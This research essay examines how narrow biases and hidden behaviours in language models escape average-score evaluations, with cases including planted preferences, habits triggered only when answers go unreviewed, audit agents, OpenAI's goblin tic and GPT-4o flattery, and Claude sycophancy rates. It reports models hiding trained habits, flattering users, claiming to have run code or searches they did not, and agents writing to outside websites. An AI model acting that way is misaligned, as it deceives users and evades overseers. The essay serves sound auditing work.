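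The most frequent tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" and the names of several chemical elements, which matched a belief about atomic numbers. The tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, but the results depended on the choice of text. Spanish or multilingual text produced color words, which matched a belief about Spanish answers, and math problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

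The researchers already had the list of beliefs when they matched the tokens to it. An auditor who saw only "Kotlin" would know where to look but not what was wrong, and would still have to write Kotlin prompts and test a specific hypothesis. Kocher and colleagues' method reduces the number of slices to search, but it requires access to the original model and both models' token scores.

### How often an audit finds a planted preference

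Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, planted simpler biases and counted how often auditors found them. One version of Llama 3.2 3B favored owls and another favored the soft drink Fanta. To create the owl version, they instructed one copy of the model to name the owl as its favorite animal. They then trained a second copy, without the instruction, to match the first copy's output probabilities on text that continued sequences of numbers and never mentioned owls.

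The researchers stopped training when the preference appeared in answers about the topic but hardly ever elsewhere. The Fanta model named Fanta in half of its answers to 50 questions about soda preferences. At that rate, someone who asks five such questions has a 97% chance of seeing Fanta named at least once. In answers to 60 questions on other subjects, the model named Fanta no more often than the original model did. That sample is small, though, and by the rule of three the true rate could be nearly 5% even if none of the 60 answers named Fanta.

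An auditor who doesn't know the topic has a much harder task. Petri, an AI agent that questions a model and reports what it finds, identified the owl preference in 37% of 30 sessions (95% Wilson interval about 22% to 54%) and the Fanta preference in 33% (about 19% to 51%). Another agent, AuditBench Investigator, identified them in only 13% and 17% of 30 sessions, respectively. Petri's figures may overstate how often such an auditor would succeed, because two of its five sets of instructions listed animals, drinks and brands among the categories to try.

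Running more sessions and trusting any positive result would not solve the problem. In about 25% of sessions with both models, auditors reported a bias toward nuclear energy that nobody had planted. With 30 sessions, a rate of 37% is only about one standard error above 25%, so an auditor who didn't know which preference was real could not reliably identify it by counting how often each came up.

By default, Petri holds long conversations based on a scenario. Talaei and colleagues replaced these with questions of under ten words and cleared the conversation after each answer, because earlier turns tended to obscure the planted preference. They call this dilution, but unlike averaging, which leaves every answer unchanged, a long conversation makes the model less likely to name the owl at all. They published no detection rates for the default conversations, so the size of the effect is unknown.

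They also replaced Petri's standard scenarios and scoring, which look for harmful behavior and would not count a fondness for owls as a finding.

To make the bias easier to find, Talaei and colleagues trained a very small add-on for the original model to imitate the suspect model. The add-on lacks the capacity to copy every change, so it mainly copies the strongest consistent one and shows the preference more clearly. Petri then found the owl preference in 70% of sessions and the Fanta preference in all 30. Larger add-ons and a full copy also learned to prefer Fanta, but Petri found that preference in only 47% of sessions. The other agent's success rate for owls rose from 13% to 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.2).

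A planted preference can also persist while an overall score improves. Talaei and colleagues took a model with a planted preference for owls and trained it further on math. Its accuracy on 200 test problems rose from 68.5% to 78.5%, but it still named owls 92% of the time when asked about the topic, down from 94%. A developer who tracked only the math score would have missed the preference.

### Habits that depend on a hidden condition

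Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, planted five habits that appeared only when a model's instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. One habit was leaving out warnings about obvious dangers. For each habit, they also trained a matching model without it.

The researchers then tried ten ways of provoking the habits, such as writing the start of the model's answer. They collected 100 answers per method from each model, and an AI judge found the habit as often in models without it as in models with it, within the margin of error. Samples of this size can reliably reveal only differences of at least 12 to 19 points or so, depending on the baseline, so the models may still have differed slightly.

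Kane and colleagues got clearer results by training each model on several hundred blatant examples of a suspected habit while letting only a small fraction of its parameters change. The models that already had the habit in hidden form began to show it generally sooner than their matches did. The difference was usually clearest when 3% to 10% of the parameters could change. Neither model learned the habit when too few could change, and both learned it when too many could.

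The method also distinguished seven models in AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviors, from the ordinary model they were built from. AuditBench's creators had trained these models not to confess. However, Kane and colleagues chose the seven partly because their behaviors were clear before any further training, so the result may not hold for subtler behaviors. An auditor using the method doesn't need to know when a habit appears, but does have to guess what the habit is.

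### From planted biases to natural ones

When researchers plant a bias in a model, they can measure how often a method misses it. Talaei and colleagues knew the owl preference was there, so they could report that Petri missed it in 63% of sessions. Movva and colleagues can't calculate what share of the preferences in Arena or PRISM their method found, because nobody has a complete list of them.

Many planted biases are probably easier to detect than natural ones. The owl preference was strong and always concerned the same word, so it suited a method that looks for one consistent change. Talaei and colleagues expect their method to work less well for biases that take many forms, such as political framing. They also planted the preference with an instruction placed before the prompt, and their add-on works in a similar way, which may have made the preference easier to detect. A natural preference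 can be as modest as the one about abortion in PRISM, and a developer has to distinguish it from everything else that training changed.

Training on a single topic also leaves unusually clear traces. For some planted topics, Kocher and colleagues mixed up to two parts of unrelated text into the training data for each part about the topic. Their method still did better than an earlier one, but real preference training covers far more subjects than these mixtures.

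Other features of planted biases make them harder to detect. The model with 52 false beliefs and the AuditBench models were trained to hide what they had learned. A model that picks up a habit by accident usually hasn't been trained to hide it, and the habit may be obvious to anyone who asks about the right topic. The detection rate for a planted bias could therefore be too high or too low for a natural one.

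Kane and colleagues also tested two natural habits. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6 35B sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run. When the researchers trained 5% of the available parameters on examples of false claims about code, Qwen's score for that behavior reached 64% of its level after full training. Its score stayed at zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. But other researchers had already discovered both habits, so these tests show only that the method can confirm a habit that is already suspected.

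These experiments cannot show how often ordinary preference training produces a narrow bias, because researchers either planted the bias themselves or chose natural cases where it was already known.

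## Two cases from deployed assistants

OpenAI has published accounts of two unintended habits that reached the public in ChatGPT. One was a tendency to mention goblins, which started under a rarely used setting. The other was flattery, which was much more widespread. Averaging partly explains why evaluations missed the first habit, but it explains less about the second.

### How a rare word gave the goblins away

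ChatGPT users can choose a personality, which adds instructions to the prompt. The instructions for "Nerdy" asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor, and OpenAI rewarded that style in training. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

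OpenAI writes that this did not look especially alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, staff and users noticed many more creatures, and a second analysis linked them to the Nerdy setting. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other settings produced 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of mentions, so the ratio of mentions per response is

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

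The word appeared about 78 times as often per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. The instructions asked for playful language, so training does not account for all of the difference. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

OpenAI did not publish how often the word appeared, so this example assumes that it appears in 1 of every 10,000 responses outside Nerdy and in 78 of every 10,000 within it. The overall rate is then 0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × 78, or about 2.9 per 10,000. The comparison is an older model that used the word once per 10,000 responses under every setting. The next table applies the earlier sample-size formula to three ways of telling the two models apart. The first row assumes, very generously, that each extra use of the word makes an acceptable answer unacceptable.

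| What the developer compares | Old model | New model | Responses needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, all settings | 80% | 79.98% | 68 million |
| Responses with "goblin", all settings | 0.01% | 0.029% | 83,000 |
| Responses with "goblin", Nerdy only | 0.01% | 0.78% | 1,000 |

The first two rows measure the same effect, about two extra goblins per 10,000 responses, and dilution shrinks both equally. Detecting it with the count takes far fewer responses because the count's baseline is close to zero and so has little noise.

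For the same reason, slicing helps less here than in the medical example, where it cut the required sample by a factor of 40. Collecting 1,000 Nerdy responses requires sampling about 42,000 responses at random, which is still half the 83,000 needed without slicing.

Someone has to think of the word before they can test it. A person trying prompts by hand would need about 10,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing the word "goblin" even once at the overall rate. A developer could instead count every word. A Bonferroni correction for 50,000 words raises the number of responses needed from 83,000 to about 350,000, which is not many for a service that had 500 million weekly users in 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But the frequencies of many words probably change between models for harmless reasons, and a significance test can't distinguish those changes from the ones that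 matter.

Noise explains why a quality score would have missed the goblins, but not why OpenAI didn't pursue them in November. By then, OpenAI had counted the goblin mentions and found that they had nearly tripled. It treated the rise as a small quirk, which would have been reasonable for a single mention in one answer. Its report describes no breakdown by personality until months later, and that breakdown pointed to the cause.

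### From one setting to the rest

OpenAI then compared responses the model had produced during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with others written for the same task. The reward for the Nerdy style tended to score those with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the compared responses answered the same task, this can't be due to Nerdy users asking different questions.

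If the reward favored neither side, roughly half the datasets would lean each way. OpenAI didn't report how many datasets there were or how strongly the reward favored creatures. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 leaning toward creatures, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. More datasets would make the evidence stronger if they were reasonably independent. OpenAI also didn't say whether the reward came from people's choices, so the case shows how a narrow reward can go wrong but may be weak evidence of what people like.

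The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the habit spread beyond it. As creature words became more common in training samples with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. This kind of spread is easy to overlook when settings are compared only with each other. If use of the word rises eightfold everywhere, it is still 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere, and Nerdy still accounts for two thirds of the mentions.

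OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own writing for training made the overuse of creature words worse. Some rewarded responses mentioned goblins, developers reused model responses as training examples, and the next model learned from them. GPT-5.5's training examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, after which creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. GPT-5.5 used them more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, so a developer who monitored only Nerdy responses would have missed this increase.

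The parallel rise fits OpenAI's explanation that the habit transferred from Nerdy to the other settings, but it would also fit some other part of training that increased creature words everywhere. Training a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI does not report having done so. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that the leaderboard site Arena confirmed the overall increase by plotting creature words across successive GPT models in its own traffic.

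### The update that flattered users

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the damage, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

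Before the release, OpenAI had run an A/B test on a small number of users and judged it by aggregate metrics such as ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the winning version, known internally as HH, did well because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that it felt off, prolonged conversations too much and praised users extravagantly.

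One reading of this case is that OpenAI's release process lacked a test for sycophancy. The behavior was common enough that a small test would probably have caught it. If the share of flattering answers had risen from 10% to 20%, for example, about 200 prompts per model would have given an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The A/B test had a worse problem than noise. People often like flattery, and when a fault raises the score, a larger sample only makes the developer more confident in the wrong decision.

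The other reading is that averages hid serious harm to a small group. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. Even if the April update had driven away every user in the first group, the share of users returning each day would have fallen by no more than 0.07 percentage points. OpenAI would have needed about 34,000 users in each group of the A/B test to detect a doubling from 0.07% to 0.14% by measuring signs of psychosis or mania directly.

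Those percentages date from months later and count people who showed signs of illness, whether or not ChatGPT had contributed. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. A group that large would be much easier to study.

The first reading fits the flattery itself better. The second is somewhat persuasive for the gravest harms, but even there the choice of metric was the first problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who came back for many hours a day while their condition got worse. A metric based on return visits would count these people as satisfied customers, so it would have been misleading even without any dilution.

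Neither reading fully explains the decision to release. Some testers had noticed the problem, but OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the metrics, which Willison (2025) calls the biggest miss. That judgment is easier to make afterward, since a company that held back every update that felt slightly off to someone would release very little. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases based on such impressions even when the metrics look good.

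The A/B test was also limited because it measured only the difference between two versions, and a sycophancy score could have had the same limit. The version that OpenAI restored, released in late March, was also sycophantic, as its chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged at the time. If both versions flatter users equally, the difference is zero however many people take part, so the developer also needs a standard for how much flattery is acceptable.

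### Slice figures from Claude

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives much more detail about individual slices. Anthropic randomly sampled a million conversations with its assistant and kept about 639,000 from distinct users. In roughly 6% of these, the user asked for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

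Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, so they contributed 0.12 × 25 = 3 points of the 9% average, a third of all the sycophancy found. The rate in the remaining guidance conversations works out to about 7%. Relationship advice made up only 0.06 × 0.12, or about 0.7%, of everything people asked Claude. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would therefore contain about seven about relationships, perhaps two of them sycophantic. Anthropic had about 4,500 relationship conversations, enough to measure the 25% rate to within about 1.3 points either way, ignoring any grader errors.

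Spirituality had the highest rate of sycophancy, but Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations. The published rates imply that spirituality made up less than about 8% of guidance conversations. A developer who wanted to protect the users most likely to encounter sycophancy would have started with spirituality.

Anthropic looked for what set relationship conversations apart and found that people pushed back against Claude in 21% of them, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Across all guidance, sycophancy was twice as common when people pushed back, at 18% compared with 9%. This can't be the main explanation for the high rate. Six extra points of pushback, each associated with a nine-point difference, add only about half a point, while the gap between relationships and everything else is about 18 points. Pushback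 may have a stronger effect in arguments about a partner, or something else about these conversations may matter more, such as hearing only one side of a quarrel. (The figures also don't quite fit together. Averaging 18% and 9% by how often people push back gives about 10%, not 9%, so Anthropic may have calculated them on somewhat different sets.)

Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems that included these kinds of pressure. In a stress test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and sycophancy also fell in other domains. The test was unusually difficult because it continued real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. If some of those conversations came from Opus 4.6, the selection may have inflated that model's rate. Anthropic also notes that many things change between models, so it can't attribute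 the improvement to the new training data.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about the company's programming tool to three product changes, not to preference training. Each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. One was a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Another change, an instruction to write less, had passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic did not publish what share of traffic each change affected, so nobody outside the company can work out how much of the difficulty in detecting the problems came from dilution in average scores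 and how much came from missing tests.

### Which failures become reports

All these accounts come from the companies that made the models. OpenAI chose which goblin figures to publish, and outsiders can't recalculate the 66.7% without its logs. A developer may also prefer to blame a missing test rather than a decision to ignore a warning. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI admitted to both, and the employees' accounts support the main points of its report, which makes the report more credible.

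A harder problem is that only detected failures get reported. Suppose models have 10 obvious faults and 40 subtle ones, and developers notice 90% of the obvious faults but only 10% of the subtle ones. They would report nine obvious faults and four subtle ones, and a reader would conclude that most faults are obvious when 80% are subtle. A habit of mentioning goblins is very conspicuous, but a slight tendency to recommend one drug over another, in only 2.5% of responses, could easily last longer without prompting complaints.

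Companies also don't publish everything they find. PC Gamer describes the goblin report as a response to days of public speculation. In September 2026, just after outside researchers documented roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Later that month OpenAI published six more incident reports. Báo Gia Lai's *OpenAI phát hiện thêm nhiều trường hợp mô hình AI* reports that OpenAI said these were not a complete list and did not indicate how often such behavior occurs. Legal reporting duties may not fill this gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that reports under the European code go to authorities,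 not the public, and that the code's categories don't cover misbehavior without measurable harm.

A random sample of conversations gives a better estimate of how common a fault is, because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this before a release. The company takes real conversations with an older model, removes that model's last response and has the new model replace it. Graders then estimate how often the new responses contain each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, and an automated audit looks for new kinds.

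After GPT-5.4's release, they ran the same audit on about 700,000 of its real conversations. A new kind of misbehavior in 0.003% of responses would appear about 20 times in a sample that size, and almost certainly at least ten times. They make the strong assumption that the audit detects anything that occurs ten times. It found no new kind of misbehavior. The conversations date from March 12 to 26, 2026, around the time the goblins were drawing attention, but the audit targeted misalignment, which presumably didn't include a fondness for goblins.

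Large samples also can't correct an unrealistic simulation. In "calculator hacking", a fault that appeared with GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, down from 11.0 for the previous model, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

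Outsiders can try the same method on public conversations. Estimates from 100,000 WildChat conversations, collected in 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent private data. That is accurate enough to distinguish common faults from rare ones. But WildChat predates the Nerdy setting, so an auditor would have to know about the setting and add its instructions to the prompts.
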